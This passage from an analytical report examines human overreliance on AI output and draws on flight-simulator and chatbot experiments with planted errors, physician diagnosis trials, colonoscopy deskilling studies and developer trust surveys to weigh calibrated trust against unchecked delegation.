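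Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) explains that this estimate is based on the average output per session. Checking the work requires less reading, because much of what an agent writes is of no further use once the work is done. But by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, so employees could not have supervised them closely even if they had skipped most of the text.

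The employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that time in meetings rose by 20% in a year, which the company attributed to a need to validate in person decisions that one employee used to make alone. Staff growth may also have contributed.

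Monitoring tools make checks quicker but shallower. A dashboard can show in seconds that an agent has finished and its tests have passed, but it won't reveal a wrong figure in a report. If the tool relies on Claude to summarise what other agents did, the summary may leave out what the reader needed to see. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that more code does not guarantee better code, but that it had seen no sign of falling quality. That is mildly reassuring, but it has the same weakness as a flat revert rate, since a company that reads less of its output is also less likely to find problems in it.

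People who check less because they are short of time may still trust the AI the right amount. Suppose an employee's agents write 20 documents a day, each document takes 6 minutes to check, and she has an hour for checking. A check prevents an average loss of 30 minutes for ten of the documents and 8 minutes for the other ten. Every check would therefore save more time than it takes, but she has time for only ten. If she checks the ten riskier documents, the checks she skips would have prevented an average of 80 minutes of losses in total. If she chooses at random, they would have prevented 190 minutes on average. She leaves ten documents unchecked either way, so counting unchecked documents can't distinguish the two cases.

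Whether she should have read the other ten depends on what she does with the time instead. If a minute of her other work is worth two minutes of checking time, a 6-minute check takes the place of work worth 12 minutes and saves only 8, so she is right to skip it. If she uses the time to start more agents whose output she won't read either, the case for skipping the check is much weaker. Each new document may still be worth having unchecked, but only if its value exceeds the harm its errors are likely to do. She has to weigh that before she delegates the work, and she can choose to delegate less.

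Lack of time is therefore compatible with both calibrated trust and overreliance. People are over-relying when they keep accepting output that is too risky to use unchecked, or spend their limited time on the wrong checks. Habit can make them more likely to choose the wrong checks. Inc. Russia cites a Drexel University professor who warns that, after months of reliable output, employees learn that checking rarely changes anything.

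Employees often don't choose how much output to take on. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for merged pull requests, so reviewing a colleague's code didn't add to a developer's own total. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of code review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

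## Experiments in which the AI's errors are known

Experimenters can plant errors in an AI's output, or set tasks with known answers, and count how many wrong outputs participants accept. A company that merges code without reading it can't make this count, because it can't tell how much of the code is faulty. A comparison group can show how people do without the AI, or with AI output that has no planted errors.

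Even people who check as often as they should will accept some errors, so the number of errors accepted does not by itself show overreliance. The most informative experiments measure whether people accept wrong output less often than correct output, and whether they check more when more depends on the output.

### Flight simulators

Researchers first used this design to study cockpit automation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared two groups doing a simulated flight task. One group had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other did not. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the computer.

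The researchers distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction even though other information contradicts it. Overall, the students without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today reported that the gap in response rates was wide.

A related report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compares how people handled the same events with and without an aid. It concludes that the aid led to the omission errors, since people without one did not make them through general inattention. But people with the aid did modestly better on events where it made no error. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails, and counting people's mistakes during its failures doesn't show that.

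In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied whether people monitor an automated system less well when its reliability is constant. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one.

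Some people in the constant condition had a consistently poor routine, so a long run of good results can't fully explain the difference. Changes in reliability may have kept the others alert. If so, chatbot users may pay least attention when a model's quality seems steady, whether high or low.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They did not monitor well while also steering and managing fuel, but it may have been reasonable to give those tasks some of their attention.

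In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a better AI aid put in less effort than those with a worse one and judged applications less accurately. Less effort is justified under the checking rule when advice improves, but the lower accuracy suggests that these recruiters cut back too far.

Making people accountable for the outcome does not reliably solve the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in airline-style cockpits, and telling them they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and those pilots may have been more careful anyway. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that were not there, so someone can sincerely report a check they never made.

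In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a warning can prompt someone to question an instruction, but there is no instruction to question when the aid fails to flag a problem. Two-person crews missed as many problems as people working alone, which is reason to doubt that a second reviewer will catch what the first one misses.

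### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a version of ChatGPT that gave wrong answers about half the time. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer that comes to mind quickly is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

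Participants could ask the assistant for help with any question. A hidden prompt made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. People with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions, and followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

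| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

The "about 51%" is the average of the two figures before it, because the AI was wrong about half the time. The columns for right and wrong AI answers also include questions on which people did not consult the AI.

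Even with an AI this unreliable, people in the first experiment did somewhat better than those without one. If they had behaved the same way at every error rate, the AI would have raised their accuracy as long as its answers were wrong less than 64% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, they would have got 69% of the questions right, compared with 46% unaided. So people can often accept an AI's wrong answers and still do better with it than without it.

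Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer without critically evaluating it. Across their experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%.

The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often people gave up thinking. The AI's wrong answer was the one people are most tempted to give, so some participants may have reached it themselves and asked the AI only to confirm it. Shaw and Nave did not record participants' own answers first, so they couldn't separate these cases from surrender.

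The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how many errors the AI caused. Suppose that people who consulted the AI would otherwise have done as well as the group without it, and that having it available made no difference on questions where they didn't consult it. Then of every 100 consultations in which the AI was wrong, about 81 ended in a wrong answer, but about 54 would have done so anyway, so the AI caused about 27 errors. That is still serious, because it is more than half of the roughly 46 consultations that would have ended in a right answer without the AI.

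Participants with the AI rated their confidence 11.7 points higher than those without it, although their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Their confidence also did not fall significantly with the number of wrong answers the AI gave them.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who said they trusted AI more followed its wrong advice more often. Lee and See cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more failures. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so participants may partly have been describing what they had just done.

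### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, these participants answered 32.6% of questions correctly, compared with 46.9% for those with unlimited time. With AI available, the figures were 38.9% and 51.9%, so the AI helped both groups by a similar amount.

In this task, people under time pressure followed 67.4% of the AI's right advice and 72.3% of its wrong advice, showing no sign that they could tell the two apart. People with unlimited time were little better at telling them apart. They followed 80.3% of the right advice and 74.6% of the wrong advice, and their slight advantage could be due to chance.

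The intervention in the third experiment had more effect. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed right advice slightly more often. As a result, they followed right advice 1.6 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.1 times in the control group. They were better at choosing when to follow the AI, whereas many of the explanations researchers have tested only change how often people follow it.

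People respond to stakes and evidence, as calibrated trust requires. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, even though they had money at stake and could see that the AI kept making mistakes.

Some of the improvement came from solving puzzles better, which makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. Accuracy without AI rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18.7 points from that higher baseline, compared with 11.7 points in the control group. Each person answered only one question without AI, so the larger drop may not be a real increase, but there is no sign that the harm from wrong advice decreased. An AI that was wrong half the time also no longer helped these people overall.

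The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. The difference is important outside the laboratory because an employer can reward accuracy but can't tell staff within seconds whether a market forecast or a legal clause is right.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

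Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

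However, the physicians did not accept everything the AI told them. Those shown planted errors put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. Even if they were right in every case without an error, they must have been right in at least 52% of the cases with one.

The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice but not that it is worse than no advice. Every participant had taken the training, so its effect is unknown. Untrained physicians might have accepted more errors. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI recommendations greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect ones reduced their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

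A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians and a more recent model, ChatGPT-5.1. It again used six cases, with planted errors in three. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families.

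The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The case ratings gave physicians an estimate of the checking rule's *p* for each recommendation, so they could concentrate on the doubtful ones. This is more useful than a general warning, which may only make people reject good advice along with bad.

But the lights are a second automated aid, and physicians may have followed them just as uncritically. The overall score can't show whether they reasoned better or just changed their answer when the light was red. Other models may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. A wrong diagnosis with a green light could then be more dangerous than one with no light.

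### From the laboratory to everyday use

In all these chatbot trials, about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who has used ChatGPT at home probably expects it to get a short puzzle right nearly every time, which may be accurate for the ordinary version. The participants' trust may have suited the product they knew, but the experimenters had secretly made it worse. If so, the results are better evidence of how slowly people notice a sharp drop in quality than of whether they trusted ChatGPT too much to begin with.

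A similar drop in accuracy can occur without deception. A person who has had excellent results with emails may ask the same model about tax law, where it makes more mistakes, and see no difference in how the answer looks. But an experiment that deliberately hides the drop can't show how often users encounter one in practice.

If an AI makes fewer errors at work than in an experiment, those errors do less damage in total, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an AI in an experiment is wrong on 50 of 100 questions and people catch 20% of the errors, which leaves 40. At work, it might be wrong on only 5 of 100, but people who have seen few mistakes might catch only 10% of them, which leaves 4.5 on average. The number of uncaught errors would then be almost nine times higher in the experiment than at work, but the share that go uncaught would be lower, at 80% rather than 90%.

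The low stakes also make it hard to call the participants careless. Suppose someone values their time at 20 cents a minute and would lose 20 cents by giving a wrong answer. If a check catches 80% of errors and the AI is wrong half the time, checking is worth up to 24 seconds. If the person believes the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking is worth less than 3 seconds. Participants in the control groups earned nothing extra for a right answer, so they had even less reason to check. The physicians had professional pride at stake, but no patient would suffer if they were wrong.

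Experiments can also take away people's best checks. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so they could check the AI only by solving the puzzle themselves. By contrast, a programmer can run the AI's code, and an office worker can ask a colleague. But many everyday AI outputs are harder to check than a puzzle answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. This deference becomes overreliance when people use the output for something important even though they can't verify it.

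The best reason to think that everyday use could be worse is that users get little feedback. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when they were told after every question whether they were right. Chatbot users rarely find this out, especially when they have missed an error, and they may have had months of apparent success. The groups without feedback are closer to ordinary life in this respect, and they followed wrong advice about four times out of five.

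None of these trials tested the kind of delegation that the directive share measures. Participants received a short answer or recommendation on a problem they could also think through on their own, rather than a whole report, where an error is easier to miss.

The trials also lasted only a single session. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that repeated use could increase or reduce people's willingness to follow bad advice. The experiments are good evidence that people accept AI errors they could have caught, but can't show that this became more common between late 2024 and August 2025.

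### Learning less while delegating

How often a check catches an error (*d* in the checking rule) depends partly on what the user knows. A programmer who has never learned how a library works can read code that misuses it without noticing the mistake. If delegation keeps people from learning such things, or leads them to forget what they knew, their checks will catch fewer errors.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. They also did not finish the task significantly faster.

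How people used the AI seemed to affect how much they learned. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin coded screen recordings and found that developers who stayed mentally engaged mostly kept their learning, while those who delegated learned less. But the developers chose how to work, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the library or found it harder, and might have scored poorly anyway. Random assignment supports the estimate of the average effect of having AI, but not the comparison between ways of using it. The sample was also small, and a single test on one library can't show how long the gap lasts.

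Average effects differ across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much people learned. In trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate performance but then reduced unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

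These trials agree more on who benefits. Contractor and Reyes found gains mainly among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Both comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because people chose what to ask for. Still, the same pattern appears in several settings, and the people who did worse used AI in the way that most resembles a directive conversation.

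People may also be slow to notice what they haven't learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option of using it, then without it again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though this may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often. But people consistently did better with the AI than without it, so someone who judges their own skill by the finished work will tend to overestimate it.

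### Losing a skill one already has

The most prominent evidence of AI users losing a skill they already had comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced it for other procedures. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

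A fall of about a fifth would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was not randomised and compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season may have contributed. The centres may also have used AI more for some kinds of patient than others, which would change who was left in the unassisted group. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

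*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure related to adenoma detection.

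| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjustment, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This counts against the idea that a period of AI use quickly ruins a doctor's own skill.

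The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish finding, though. For its experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a moderate loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case using it would have done little to weaken their own skills.

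Inexperienced doctors would normally improve with practice, so an unchanged result might hide some loss of skill. Several of them also performed few procedures in the final phase, including two who did fewer than 20. A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared the independent work of six newly trained doctors and reports better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

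The evidence that AI reduces existing skill is weak and mixed. The evidence that people learn less when they ask AI for solutions is stronger, though it comes mostly from short experiments. Either effect could eventually turn calibrated trust into overreliance.

### How a good habit can go bad

The user in the earlier example spends 3 minutes on each check and loses an hour to each error she doesn't catch. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and she catches 80% of its errors, she finds 8 errors in every 100 outputs. She correctly infers an error rate of 10% and keeps checking because that is above her threshold of 6.25%. She still misses errors in 2 of every 100 outputs.

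Suppose that after a year of delegating this kind of work, she catches only 40% of errors. The model still makes 10 errors in 100 outputs, but she now finds only 4 of them. If she still believes that she catches 80%, she will infer that the error rate has fallen to 5%. That is below her threshold, so she stops checking, and all 10 errors get through. She followed the evidence and applied her rule correctly, but she mistook her own decline for an improvement in the model.

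Her skill has declined, so her own check is no longer worth 3 minutes. A colleague who could still catch 80% of the errors in 3 minutes would reduce the expected loss from 6.0 minutes per output to 4.2, but she doesn't ask because she believes that the error rate is 5%. She now overrelies on the model, although she began with well-calibrated trust and never decided to be less careful.

If the model really does improve, to an error rate of 4%, she would lose 2.4 minutes per output by checking nothing, less than she lost when her skill was at its best. For many tasks, a user can lose a skill without harm if the model becomes reliable enough or if there is still a good check that doesn't depend on the skill, such as an automated test. The risk is greatest in work where the model still makes mistakes that only an expert would notice.

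Loss of skill probably explains little of the rise in directive use up to August 2025. Directive use fell in November, and people who had lost the ability to do or judge the work themselves would be unlikely to have recovered it by then.

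## What people say about trust and checking

Behaviour alone often can't show why someone skipped a check, so researchers have to ask them. But people misremember what they did, and rewording a question can change the results a lot.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and most were under 35. Each participant described three real tasks, which left 936 usable examples. For each task, participants rated on a five-point scale their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. They also answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically, and said yes for 59%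 of the examples.

For each additional point of confidence in the AI, the odds that someone reported thinking critically on a task were about half as high. With one more point, someone who would otherwise report critical thinking on 70% of tasks would report it on 54%. The odds were about 30% higher for each additional point of confidence in doing the task unaided, and about 36% higher for each point of confidence in evaluating the output, though the evidence for these two links is weaker.

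Whether trust is calibrated or excessive, people who are confident in the AI would be expected to scrutinise it less. That is sensible if the AI does well at the tasks they trust it with, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether its outputs were right. The link between self-confidence and scrutiny fits the checking rule, since people who know a subject get more out of a check. It is less reassuring for people who don't know the subject, because some participants who doubted their own ability accepted the AI's output by default. They needed a check that didn't depend on their own knowledge.

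Participants' general trust in generative AI had no detectable link with critical thinking once the analysis included their confidence on each task. People therefore seem to distinguish between tasks, as calibrated trust requires, but this result doesn't show whether they do so correctly.

The reasons participants gave also partly support the view that their trust is calibrated. Of the 319, 116 mentioned possible bad consequences as a reason to think critically, and 55 said that some tasks were too trivial to need it. Microsoft Research, where most of the researchers work, summarises this by saying that people review output less critically when they see the stakes as low and more thoroughly when they are higher. But these are people's own explanations, and someone who overlooks a risk will sincerely call the task low-stakes. Another 44 participants mentioned a lack of time. One sales representative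 had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and had little time to think about what the AI produced.

Much of the checking that participants described would not appear in a chat record. Far more people mentioned comparing output with outside sources (114) than following up references the AI had given (23). A nurse, for example, compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines.

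The 59% covers more than checking, because participants also counted setting a goal or improving a prompt as critical thinking. The researchers had explained the concept beforehand with examples such as verifying code, which may have reminded people of checks they would otherwise have forgotten, or encouraged them to report checks they hadn't done. Participants also said that evaluating and quality-checking took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples they rated, and more effort in 16%. Less effort could mean that the AI made checking easier or that people checked less.

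### Using output without evaluating it

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues asked a much larger group about unchecked use in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). They found that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). Only 46% are willing to trust AI systems.

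These figures count everyone who has relied on AI without evaluating its output, however often they did so, which means they aren't direct evidence of overreliance. Someone who checks 95 outputs out of 100 is counted the same as someone who checks none, even though the first person may have skipped only the five that didn't matter.

The figure for mistakes has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI makes an error in 5% of its outputs, and a careful employee checks every output and catches 80% of the errors. She still misses an error in about one output in 100. After 100 outputs, she has a 63% chance of having used at least one that contains an error, so careful people probably report mistakes too. The figure also leaves out mistakes people never noticed, and it doesn't show how many they would have made without AI.

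The survey took place at about the same time as Anthropic's first sample, when the directive share was 27%. It shows that unchecked use was already common then, but it can't show whether unchecked use grew as the share rose.

### Developers' use and trust over time

The best-known source of trend data is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey has covered AI tools since 2023. The 2025 edition ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). In the table, the figures on use and attitudes come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), those on trust from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), and those on distrust from ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*.

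| Year | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of the output | Distrust it | View AI tools positively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |

Jeffrey, in *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less*, reports about the same drop in trust, but from a lower starting point (40% to 29%).

Stack Overflow cautions that it added a neutral answer in 2025, which shifted some responses. The new answer is unlikely to explain the whole change, because it should have drawn people away from distrust as well as trust. Instead, distrust rose by 15 points, and the share of developers who expressed neither trust nor distrust fell from 26% to 21%.

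In 2026, Stack Overflow changed its question to ask how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, and offered a set of conditions as answers instead of a scale. The survey ran from June to August, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), and 14,304 of its 30,903 respondents answered this question.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
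| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it only for low-risk work | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow (2026) adds up the first four answers and reports that over 87% had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But comparing the two editions doesn't show whether trust rose or fell. A developer who reads every line of AI code before using it could honestly have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "trust it when the output is easy to verify" in 2026. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would look like a fall.

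Answers to the question about general attitudes changed less. In 2026, 62% viewed AI tools favourably, slightly more than the year before, and about 21% viewed them unfavourably, roughly the same share. Enthusiasm had stopped declining but had recovered only slightly.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers, whom the company recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. They are therefore not a random sample of developers, and programmers who still visit the site when a chatbot could answer their question may be more sceptical of AI than those who have left. The company also sells its archive of human answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy, so it benefits if developers say they want sources.

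### Why use can rise while trust falls

People may be using AI more while trusting it less because they can check its output. If writing a function by hand takes half an hour, and reading and testing an AI's version takes five minutes, even an unreliable tool can save time. This explanation fits the 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify its output, and it fits the tasks people use AI for. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes can do immediate harm.

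People who say they trust output they can verify may not actually verify it. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, asked about this more directly in a survey of over 1,100 developers. It invited them in October 2025, partly through its own user forum, according to Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. At least 48% of respondents therefore did not fully trust the code and did not always check it.

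Sonar's figures suit a company that sells automated checks, but they don't prove that developers neglect checking. Full trust is a very high standard, and the checking rule doesn't require a check every time. A developer may reasonably commit a throwaway script unread. The figures would be more worrying if the unchecked code went into important systems. 58% of the developers used AI on mission-critical services, but Sonar's results don't show whether they checked less there.

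Other people use AI under pressure. A software engineer in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) finds coding with AI less fulfilling. No manager is pushing him to use it, but he fears being left behind if he doesn't. Someone in that position can trust AI less each year and still use it more. If the pressure also leaves them too little time to check its output, they rely on it too much even though their opinion of it is realistic. Lee and colleagues' sales representative may be an example.

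People may also answer about AI in general but act on their experience with one tool. A programmer who has read about AI inventing court citations may say that AI is untrustworthy and still rely on an assistant that has written good database queries for months. Lee and colleagues' results support this explanation, since confidence on the specific task predicted scrutiny and general trust did not. If the same holds for Stack Overflow's respondents, their general trust could fall by ten points without changing how they treat a particular piece of code.

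The falling trust could be a sign of better calibration. Someone who has only tried AI on small problems hasn't seen many of its failures, and will see more with regular use. Trust among users can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if later users are more sceptical than early ones.

The 2025 survey took place in the middle of the rise in directive use on Claude.ai. If developers had been delegating more because they were increasingly convinced that AI was always right, their stated trust should have been rising. It was falling, which is evidence against overreliance driven by growing faith in AI. People could still be overrelying on AI because they have doubts but no time to check its work, or because they distrust AI in general but trust the tool they use. Most of these developers used ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so their opinions may differ from those of Claude's users.

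### What people who delegate more believe

Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and compared people's answers with their own use of Claude from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person across chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and calculated each person's automation share. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, with five answers from "almost none" to "nearly all". People with a higher automation share thought AI could already do more of their work, and expected it to do more in a year. They were also more optimistic about its effects on all six aspects of work Anthropic asked about, especially pay and the ability to find a new job.

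Anthropic offers two explanations for the link between delegating to AI and believing in it. People who hand over whole tasks may find out what AI can do, or people who already believe in AI may be more willing to hand tasks over. Both are plausible, but it's also possible that people who delegate without checking overrate AI because they miss its failures. The survey can't rule this out, because Anthropic compared people's beliefs with how they used Claude, not with how often Claude got their tasks right.

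Less experienced workers' answers raise the same question. People in their first year of work put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points higher than those with at least 15 years' experience. Junior work may be easier to automate, and experienced respondents often said that AI lacks the judgment and knowledge of context that their jobs need. But it also takes experience to see what is wrong with a competent-looking draft. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a similar gap in a survey of 28,945 developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. The beginners could be right, since their own solutions are probably worse than those of experienced developers.

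Of Anthropic's respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and this share was roughly the same however much people automated. People who automated more were more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic contrasts the learning result with the common worry that people who delegate stop learning, but notes that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while people report learning more. That caveat deserves more weight than the result, because people who asked AI for finished solutions did worse on later tests in several experiments.

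The respondents are also an unusual group. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but those who answered may differ from those who didn't. Leaving out infrequent users also removes many people who were disappointed. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Only 12% were women, who automated less than men in similar occupations. Enthusiasts may delegate more and expect more from AI. Anthropic found that the link between automation and optimism hardly changed when it controlled for how long people had used Claude.ai, but that is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

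### Feeling faster and being faster

METR's 2025 randomised trial compared people's estimates with measured results, which most surveys don't do. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

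They read the AI's code before passing it on, and rejected more than half of what it generated. Some of the lost time went on reviewing and cleaning up its output. This is not overreliance by the definition used here, because few errors may have got through. They misjudged whether delegation was worthwhile at all.

For example, suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Writing the request and waiting for the output takes 10 minutes, and checking it takes another 10 and catches every fault. If the output is faulty, the developer discards it and does the work herself. With a 40% chance of a fault, delegating takes 44 minutes on average (20 + 0.4 × 60), but with an 80% chance it takes 68. A developer who believes the chance is 40% when it is really 80% will keep delegating and lose an average of eight minutes per task, even though she catches every fault. If she leaves the chat after one failed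 attempt, the conversation may well count as directive.

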